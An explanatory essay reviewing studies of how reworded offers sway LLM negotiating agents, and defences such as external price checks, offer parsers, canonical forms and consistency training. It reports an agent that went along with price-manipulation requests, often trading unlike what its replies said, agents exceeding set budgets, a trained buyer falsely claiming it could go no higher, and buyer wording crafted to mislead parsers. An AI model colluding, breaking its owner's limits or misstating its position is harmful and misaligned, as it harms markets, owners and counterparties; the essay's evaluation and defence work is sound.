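For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. The chance of a good outcome was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. Each scenario had three versions with the same facts. The gain version might mention a 60 percent chance of success, and the loss version a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. The third version was neutral. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

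The researchers had valid answers to all three versions in 6,644 groups, each consisting of one scenario at one probability with one model. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 groups (32.4 percent). Only 42 groups changed directly between "yes" and "no". Under the loss wording, "uncertain" became "no" in 1,301 groups and "yes" became "uncertain" in 681. These two changes account for 92 percent of the differences and both make the advice less favourable, whereas random disagreement would have gone in both directions about equally.

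Direct reversals occurred in only 0.6 percent of groups, but a selling agent that faces an expiring offer has to accept or refuse. If its software treats "uncertain" as a refusal, every change from "yes" to "uncertain" becomes a reversal, and by the published counts the decision would differ in about 11 to 13 percent of groups. If the software treats "uncertain" as acceptance, the changes from "uncertain" to "no" become reversals instead, and the decision would differ in 20 to 22 percent. A model might answer differently without an "uncertain" option, so a tester should remove the option and ask again.

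Rewording changed the answers much more often than ordinary noise did. In a smaller test with three models, answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time when the wording was the same, and 34.3 percent of the time when one version was worded as a gain and the other as a loss. When the researchers stated both probabilities in every message, disagreement between the versions fell to 6.7 percent, about the level of the noise. Such a drop is almost inevitable if the two messages become nearly identical. Telling the models to rely on the underlying probabilities reduced the disagreement only to 22.8 percent.

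Reasoning models also changed their recommendations when the wording changed. In the main test, GPT-5 did so in 33.4 percent of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini was the least consistent, at 63.3 percent. Ge and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, insensitive to framing. In the smaller test, its answer changed in only 14.1 percent of comparisons, so its rate seems to depend on the scenarios and on how the message is written.

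The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, but it can't work out whether a 40 percent chance of success justifies a treatment without information about how much the patient minds the side effects. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios do not fully specify the user's preferences. This leaves more to judgement, so the wording can have more influence.

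### A request to push down the price of silver

The experiments so far tested one answer at a time. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript, tested an agent over a long series of chats based on transcripts from a lawsuit over silver price-fixing. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. In each episode, it received 58 messages from another bank, UBS, including six requests to help push the price. Margolin wrote all the messages in five versions and ran ten episodes of each. For each version, the table shows what the first request added to "Can you help me push silver down?" and how often the agent went along with the six requests.

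| Wording | Added to the first request | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Credit | A gain, plus "your weight makes that happen" | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Blame | A loss, plus "you're the one I need to change that" | 20 of 60 (33%) |

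Compared with neutral wording, the increases for loss (p = 0.007) and blame (p = 0.0003) are unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain wording made no clear difference. "Went along" means that the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted, which doesn't prove that it meant to collude. The agent's replies often didn't match its trades. With loss wording, it agreed to 20 of the 60 requests in its replies but made the matching trade for only 2 of those, and it made 13 more trades without agreeing to them.

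Helping to manipulate a market is wrong however the request is phrased, just as accepting 95 euros is wrong for an agent with a strict floor of 100. The experiment therefore shows that what a counterparty writes can raise an agent's error rate, but it is less clear that gain-loss framing is the cause.

The blame wording adds content, since it makes the agent responsible for the outcome and suggests that its trade will be decisive. The plain loss wording also adds content, because it claims that both banks are losing money at the current price. In the market update that Margolin prints for the first request, the agent held no silver and had made neither a profit nor a loss, so the claim was false for that agent. An agent that believed the claim would have a new reason to sell, though a bad one.

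Comparing loss wording with gain wording is fairer, because both claim that the two banks have money at stake. Agents went along with 35 of 120 requests worded as loss or blame and 17 of 120 worded as gain or credit, a difference of 15 percentage points (p = 0.001). Even these two wordings aren't equivalent, because a bank that would profit from a fall is not necessarily losing money now. A stricter pair would be "Each of us earns $50,000 more if silver closes at 28.20 than at 28.40" and "Each of us earns $50,000 less if silver closes at 28.40 than at 28.20", with the banks holding positions that make both statements true.

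The wording also mattered mainly in the first two of each episode's six requests, which the overall average obscures. Based on the published percentages, agents with loss or blame wording complied with 31 of 40 of these early requests, and those with gain or credit wording complied with 17 of 40. In the last four requests of each episode, they complied with 4 of 80 and 0 of 80, respectively. Every episode had the same order of requests, so the difference may have shrunk because the wording lost its effect or because the later requests were easier to refuse.

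Testing single messages would have revealed only part of the effect. Margolin changed either the latest request or the conversation before it in saved decisions. After a neutral conversation, wording the request as a loss raised the model's probability of agreeing from 18 to 30 percent. A neutral request after a loss-worded conversation raised it to 44 percent. But a gain-worded conversation also raised it, to 41 percent, even though agents in the gain-worded episodes rarely agreed, so this probability is only a rough guide to actual trades.

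A second model, Ministral 3 14B, complied with 27 percent of neutral requests, 23 percent of those with loss wording and 33 percent of those with blame wording. None of these differences was significant, but there were only five episodes per wording. Across the five neutral episodes, the compliance rates were 83, 50, 0, 0 and 0 percent. With so much variation in so few episodes, the test could easily have missed an effect as large as Gemma's.

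### Auctions with a known best bid

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested gain-loss wording in an auction where the right answer is known. Three bidders each learn what an item is worth to them, between $0 and $49, and submit one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays, so her best bid is what the item is worth to her. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid $2.67 too little on average.

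In the gain version, the agent was told that it could only gain money. In the loss version, it was given a starting sum, with outcomes described as losses from that sum, and told to think carefully about what it might lose. The average bid was $2.51 too low with the gain version and $3.44 too low with the loss version. Three other reframings, including one that described payments as deductions from the agent's own money, brought no consistent improvement either.

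The researchers also had agents rank four schools for a student in a system where the best strategy is to rank them honestly. With the standard instructions, the agents put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Most reframings increased this error rate, and one that contrasted a buying price with a selling price raised it to about 12.6 percent.

These versions aren't strictly equivalent to the standard instructions. The starting sum makes the bidder richer without changing its best bid, and "think carefully" is an extra instruction. The promise that the agent can only gain is false if it bids too much. If the item is worth 20 dollars to the agent and it bids 30 against a rival's 25, it wins, pays 25 dollars and ends up 5 dollars worse off.

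### Why a noisy average does not establish invariance

With the loss version, the average size of the bidding error rose from $3.13 to $3.73, but the increase was far from significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A reader could easily conclude that the wording had no effect.

But Zhu and colleagues had set two margins in advance for what would count as no effect, a strict one of 50 cents and a looser one of a dollar. The estimated change of 60 cents is outside the strict margin. That estimate also combines four models, and the error fell for Claude but rose for the other three. If one agent raises its threshold by 3 euros after a loss-worded offer and another lowers it by 3, the average shift is zero, but a buyer who knows which agent he faces can still exploit that agent's shift.

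To show that wording has no important effect, a tester needs an equivalence test. She first chooses the largest shift the owner would consider harmless, say 1 euro. She then runs two tests, one to rule out a shift of +1 euro or more and one to rule out a shift of −1 euro or less. At the 5 percent level, she can rule out both if the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −1 and +1.

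Suppose one agent has an estimated shift of 0.5 euros with an interval from −2 to 3, and another has a shift of 0.6 with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9. Only the second shift is statistically significant, yet the second agent passes and the first does not, because the first agent's data are compatible with a 3-euro loss on every sale. The card study's criterion works the same way but is slightly stricter because it uses a 95 percent interval. Under that criterion, GPT-4o's 6-point gap counted as inconclusive rather than as a success.

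### Where a negotiator is most exposed

Gain-loss wording had its clearest effects on choices that the given facts didn't settle, such as choosing between a gamble and a certain payout with the same average, or advising a user whose preferences were unknown. A reasoning model would probably refuse a fixed offer of 95 euros against a floor of 100 under either wording, because it only has to compare two numbers, though none of these experiments tested that. Offers with uncertain parts require more judgement. If the shop bidding for forty chairs can return unsold ones, "we expect to keep 80 percent" and "we expect to return 20 percent" are a good pair to test first.

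The evidence on current models is limited. The card study used only models that answered without reasoning, the silver result depends on one small model, and Zhu and colleagues chose their models because they still made enough errors to study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to be the most recent model in any of these gain-loss comparisons, and it changed its advice in more than a fifth of cases.

A further experiment could show whether reasoning models are sensitive to the wording itself or only lack the information to decide. The tester would give the same model the advice scenarios first as written, then with the user's preferences stated as sums of money so that it can calculate an answer. If the recommendations no longer change with the wording once the preferences have amounts, a negotiating agent mainly needs better instructions about what its owner values. If they still change, the model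 is failing to use information it already has.

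## Ways to make the threshold hold under any wording

Better instructions about what an owner values might make an agent's judgement more consistent, but agents also break explicit numerical limits in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 products and five budgets, or about 2,250 negotiations in each role. The buyer's prompt contained three instructions to stay within budget, and the seller's prompt prohibited sales below the wholesale cost. The table shows how often each model broke these limits.

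| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

(Zhu and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5 went over budget in more than 10 percent of cases, which doesn't fit the 6.25 percent in their own table.)

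The averages understate how often models go over budget for buyers with little money. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the violations come from the three lower budgets. The rate at those budgets must be about five thirds of the average, or 5 percent for o4-mini and nearly 20 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest budget was 80 percent of the seller's cost, so any deal broke at least one side's limit. Qwen2.5-7B still sold below cost in almost 18.5 percent of those negotiations.

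Nobody reworded an offer in this experiment, so these rates describe ordinary bargaining. Newer models seem to do better, since seven of the 13 in TERMS-Bench never went beyond their limits. But an owner who has announced a floor of 100 euros needs it to hold against a buyer looking for a weak spot. She could put a fixed rule outside the model, convert every offer into one standard form, or have the model trained to keep to its limit.

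### A fixed rule outside the model

The owner can leave the bargaining to the model and have a short program check every acceptance before it goes out. For the bicycle, the program would send an acceptance only if

net price ≥ 100 euros

A threshold check compares two numbers and ignores the rest of the buyer's message. Models sometimes fail at even this comparison. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation over a bottle of cologne in which the buyer's agent has a budget of $56. When the seller asks for $60, the agent's private reasoning describes the price as "still within my budget ($56)".

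Xia and colleagues already divided the work between a model and a program in 2024. In their buyer's agent, a deterministic offer generator calculates the price of each offer and the model puts it into words. Liu and colleagues object that such designs take the bidding strategy away from the model. A floor check takes away much less, because the model still chooses every offer and the program can only veto offers.

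Liu and colleagues used a check of this kind while training a buyer. Their software intercepted any turn in which the seller went below its cost, so the seller's floor held in every deal, whatever the buyer wrote. Without the check, the buyer could have learned to exploit the seller's slips instead of learning to bargain.

Let c(x) be the net price that the software extracts from a message x. The rule uses only c(x), so it treats messages x and y alike whenever c(x) = c(y). The 100-euro floor can fail only if the software extracts a price of 100 euros or more from an offer that is worth less.

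Payment systems can apply the same rule to buyers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a mandate with a price limit before an agent goes shopping. A prepaid card also limits spending, and because it checks the sum charged, the wording of the deal can't affect it. However, the check happens only at payment. If an agent with 100 euros on its card agrees to pay 110, the payment fails after the seller has sent other buyers away. A program that checks the agreement first avoids this, but it must hold back the agent's messages as well as the transaction, because "Deal, 110 it is" is a promise even if the software then cancels the purchase.

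A limit also doesn't prevent bad deals within it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budget was 20 percent above it, often after the seller had asked for their budget early on and they had revealed it. Buyers with ample budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. A budget check would have approved all of these purchases. Similarly, price limits in Lee and Park's pricing study stopped one model's firms from losing money but left them with hardly any profit.

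An outside rule lets the owner keep her true limit out of the model's instructions, so the agent can't disclose it. But the agent will sometimes try to accept an offer that the rule blocks. If the agent always replies in a recognisable way when blocked, a buyer can find the limit by raising his offer until the reply changes.

### Reading "105 less a 10-euro rebate, plus fees"

The rule moves the risk from the model's judgement to the parser, the software that turns a message into a net price. If a buyer offers "105 euros less a 10-euro rebate, plus fees", and the fees come to 6 euros, the parser has to combine all three amounts correctly.

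| How the parser treats the message | Net price for the owner | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the first number | 105 | Allows the sale |
| The buyer pays the fees to the marketplace | 105 − 10 = 95 | Blocks it |
| The buyer pays the fees to the owner, at no cost to her | 105 − 10 + 6 = 101 | Allows it |
| The owner pays the fees to the marketplace | 105 − 10 − 6 = 89 | Blocks it |

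The first row is an error, but each of the others is a possible meaning of the message. The correct one depends on who pays the fees and to whom. A parser without that information can't choose between them, so it needs a third kind of result, "unclear", which blocks the sale and makes the agent ask.

Testing a parser is much easier than testing a negotiator because the tester knows the correct answer. She starts with a set of terms, such as a price of 105, a rebate of 10 and a fee of 6 that the buyer pays to the marketplace, and writes them out in hundreds of ways. The parser should return 95 every time. The tests from the bicycle example also apply here, with prices in place of acceptance rates. Equivalent messages must give the same net price, and raising the rebate by 1 euro must lower the net price by exactly 1 euro.

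A tester should count the parser's two kinds of error separately. If the parser reads 95 as 105, the negotiator accepts an offer below its floor, while reading 105 as 95 makes it lose a sale. A parser that answers "unclear" to everything would never let through an offer below the floor, so the tester also has to count how many plain offers the parser fails to read.

A parser that works well in one study can be unsafe as a guard. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the price from each seller's message, with orders to ignore insurance, warranties, gifts and accessories. One of the examples in its prompt is an offer at 15,500 dollars with an optional warranty for 1,200, from which it should extract 15,500. That makes sense for comparing product prices. But suppose a buyer has a budget of 16,000 dollars and the seller makes the warranty compulsory. A guard with the same orders would approve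 the purchase at 15,500, and the buyer would owe 16,700. (The violation rates in the first table also depend on this parser, so they may include some misreadings and miss some real violations.)

The marketplace can make terms easier to parse by having buyers enter them in a form. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, each turn has a line of dialogue and a separate action that can include its own price, but the two don't always match. In one of the printed negotiations, the seller's dialogue proposes meeting at 35 dollars, while its action only rejects the buyer's offer and contains no price.

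That mismatch did no harm, but a buyer could create one deliberately. He could enter 105 euros in the form and ask in the text for 10 euros back at the handover. If the agent agrees, the program approves a sale at 105 and the owner ends up with 95. The form should state that it contains every payment between the two sides, and the agent should have no power to promise anything outside it.

If buyers may write freely, a language model will probably have to do the parsing, and a buyer can choose wording to mislead it. As a crude cross-check, a second program can list every number in the message and mark the offer as unclear unless the parser has accounted for each one. If the parser read "105 with a rebate of 10" as 105, the check would flag the offer because the 10 was unaccounted for. It would also flag an offer from a shop at 105 Mill Street, but a second look takes little effort. The check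 would miss a rebate written as "a tenner", so the tester should include number words and slang in the test offers.

### One standard form for every offer

A fixed rule protects only the floor. For offers above the floor, the agent still reads the buyer's own words, so it may accept "104 euros" but counter "10,400 cents". To prevent this, the owner can have software convert every offer into a standard form and show the model only that. All eight wordings of the 95-euro offer would then reach the model as something like "Bicycle, 95 euros net, cash, Saturday".

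If two messages have the same canonical form, the model receives identical input and is equally likely to accept either. The threshold shift between them is exactly zero, both above and below the floor. Answers can still vary from run to run, but not because of the wording.

The software has to convert the whole conversation, because otherwise the model could still read the buyer's earlier messages. It also has to resolve references such as "I'll give you 5 more", which a parser that reads one message at a time can't do.

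A model can answer every wording consistently and still answer badly. It may treat "95 euros" differently from "EUR 95.00", so the form chosen for offers determines which behavior becomes consistent. The tester can run the acceptance test on several forms and choose one whose midpoint is close to what the owner wants.

The main cost is the loss of useful context. In the earlier example, rude buyers failed to turn up 25 percent of the time and civil ones about 5 percent. The owner also had a guaranteed offer of 100 euros, which would gain her 20. An agent that sees tone takes 104 from a civil buyer and falls back on the guaranteed offer when the buyer is rude, while an agent that sees only the price takes 104 from everyone:

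with tone: 0.76 × 22.2 + 0.24 × 20 ≈ 21.7 euros

without tone: 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 10 = 20.6 euros

Removing the tone costs the owner about 1.10 euros per offer, but it could still be worthwhile. If one buyer in six knew a wording that gained him 7 euros, as the rebate did, she would lose slightly more than 1.10 euros per offer on average.

She can keep some of the context by adding fields, for instance for an inspection report or the buyer's record of turning up. The natural choice is to include exactly the features that the agent has promised to consider. Each added field is another that the parser can misread, and a buyer can make up the contents of any field he fills in himself, such as "Final offer: yes". A record of missed appointments is harder to fake because it comes from the marketplace.

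### A buyer trained on its own savings

Training changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer's agent with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each outcome by a formula and no person has to judge it. The agent ran on a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters and bargained with an untrained copy of the same model over products from Amazon. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price, the reward for a deal is

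R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. For the cologne, B was 56 dollars and C was 23.24. A deal at 30 dollars earns 26 / 32.76 ≈ 0.79, and a deal at 56 earns nothing. No deal also scores 0. If the buyer proposes a price above its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a score of −1.

In each of 60 training steps, the software ran eight negotiations for each of 64 products, then trained the buyer to favor replies that scored above the average for their product. Over-budget proposals almost vanished within the first few steps. The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products, first with an ordinary seller and then with three hostile ones. One begged for a higher price, one insulted and threatened the buyer, and one refused almost every offer.

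The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, how often the buyer proposed a price over its budget. GPT-5.4, run with high reasoning effort, was the strongest of the general-purpose models.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 (0.10%) | 0.01 (10.35%) | 0.40 (0.00%) |
| Begging | 0.70 (0.20%) | −0.02 (7.81%) | 0.38 (0.00%) |
| Insulting | 0.50 (0.20%) | −0.16 (18.95%) | 0.23 (0.00%) |
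| Unyielding | 0.12 (1.17%) | −0.37 (36.72%) | 0.03 (0.00%) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.13 and about zero, but the trained buyer scores higher than GPT-5.4 in both sets of figures. The buyer also did better than two large reasoning models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, against every seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, which the buyer had never faced in training, the buyer's reward was 0.41 and it never went over budget.

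Training got the buyer much better prices and made it go over budget far less often. GPT-5.4 kept to the budget at least as well without any such training, though the difference is too small to establish. The published standard errors imply that the trained buyer went over budget once in 1,024 negotiations with the ordinary seller, and that GPT-5.4 never did in 512. At 95 percent confidence, the true rates could be as high as 0.5 percent for the trained buyer and 0.6 percent for GPT-5.4.

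The seller's behaviour still affected the trained buyer. The buyer went over budget in 6 of 512 negotiations with the unyielding seller, and a rise that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The unyielding seller also turned down more offers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Even so, the buyer should have walked away rather than exceed its budget.

In one of the printed negotiations, the trained buyer has a budget of 56 dollars for the cologne but offers 30 and tells the seller, "I can go no higher." The false claim works. The training penalises only deals that exceed the private budget, so it gives the buyer no reason to tell the truth about its limit and some reason to bluff. To make an announced threshold hold, a developer would also have to penalise any deal beyond the announced price.

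*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of training to a seller, a role closer to that of the bicycle owner's agent. The seller bargains with several buyers in separate conversations, has a limited number of messages to divide among them, and loses reward if it proposes or accepts a price below its private cost. The trained seller earned substantially more than frontier models, and its strategies also worked with negotiating styles and budget ranges absent from its training.

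### Training the model to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training targets sensitivity to wording directly, whereas a reward for profit affects it only indirectly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each training pair has a clean question and a wrapped version that adds the user's preference for a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

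The first of two methods trains the model to give the wrapped question the same answer it gave to the clean one. The second trains the model so that, over the words that end both prompts, its activations for the wrapped prompt come close to those for the clean one. In a preliminary test on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers copied the clean activations directly into the wrapped run. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 percent.

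Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with its reasoning turned off. The first method did not lower scores on ordinary questions.

In the bicycle example, the tester could take the pairs from their own list, using the plain offer as the clean prompt and the long email as the wrapped one. The second method would suit the email better than the German offer, because a translation shares hardly any words with the original and there would be almost nothing to match except the end of the prompt.

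Consistency training copies mistakes along with good answers. The imaginary seller accepts the plain 95-euro offer in 10 of 100 runs, and if those acceptances go into the training data, the model will learn to accept 95 euros in every wording about as often. The developer can filter them out with the fixed rule, under which every acceptance below 100 euros is wrong. Irpan and colleagues say the method strengthens good behaviour a model already has and doesn't teach it anything new.

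The two versions in each pair must also state the same terms. If only the long email says that the shop will pay a month late, the model learns to ignore late payment. A faulty paraphrase can therefore do more harm in training than in a test, where it produces one false alarm.

### What training cannot rule out

Penalties work only on failures that occur during training. Liu and colleagues' buyer went through 60 × 512 = 30,720 training negotiations. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per negotiation would occur about 31 times and be penalized each time. A failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance would have a 74 percent probability of never occurring during training.

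A wording that no training partner uses is a more serious gap, because the agent is never penalised for yielding to it, however reliably it would work. The sellers in training were all copies of one model with ordinary instructions. Real buyers and sellers will try other things, and those who meet the same agent repeatedly can learn from its answers. Adding more wordings to the training set narrows the gap, but the tester then needs new ones for the test, since success on wordings the agent has practised is weak evidence of success on others.

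A language model that samples its output at random, as the trained buyer did, can also accept a forbidden offer by chance, because it normally gives every possible next word some probability. Training can make such an acceptance very unlikely, but it doesn't make the probability zero. Always choosing the most probable word removes this source of error, though for some messages that word may still be "accept". Even rare acceptances add up if buyers can keep trying.

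A fixed rule behind a trained model makes up for much of this. The rule blocks the rare acceptance below 100 euros, if the parser reads the price correctly, and the training helps the agent get more than 100. The developer should record each acceptance the rule blocks to see which wordings still mislead the model.

### Signed mandates and negotiating norms

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate for people (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Loupia (2026) explains in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company wants to understand how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. NDTV Profit adds that it is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, including how often an agent should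 ask its user for guidance. A good time for the agent selling the bicycle to ask would be when the parser marks an offer as unclear.

Anthropic has considered a signed statement of an agent's instructions, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. Such a statement would make a threshold more reliable if software enforced it. If the marketplace's software reads the signed limit and blocks every sale below it, a buyer who checks the signature knows that no wording will get him the bicycle for 93, as long as the parser works.

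Schelling's house buyer could not get out of his bet without losing money. An owner who can sign a new limit of 90 euros whenever she likes has committed herself to very little, and a patient buyer might wait for her to do so. The mandate would have to bind her for a stated period, say until Sunday, or carry a penalty for withdrawing it. She would also want to sign only a floor she is willing to publish, since showing buyers her true minimum of 80 euros would encourage them to offer exactly that.

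According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers have suggested that agents may need to be certified, much as brokers and financial advisers have to pass licensing exams, and tested on whether they have understood their clients. An exam for agents with price limits could include reworded offers and deliberately awkward rebates and fees. Examiners would have to keep the wordings secret and replace them regularly so that developers couldn't train their agents on the exam.
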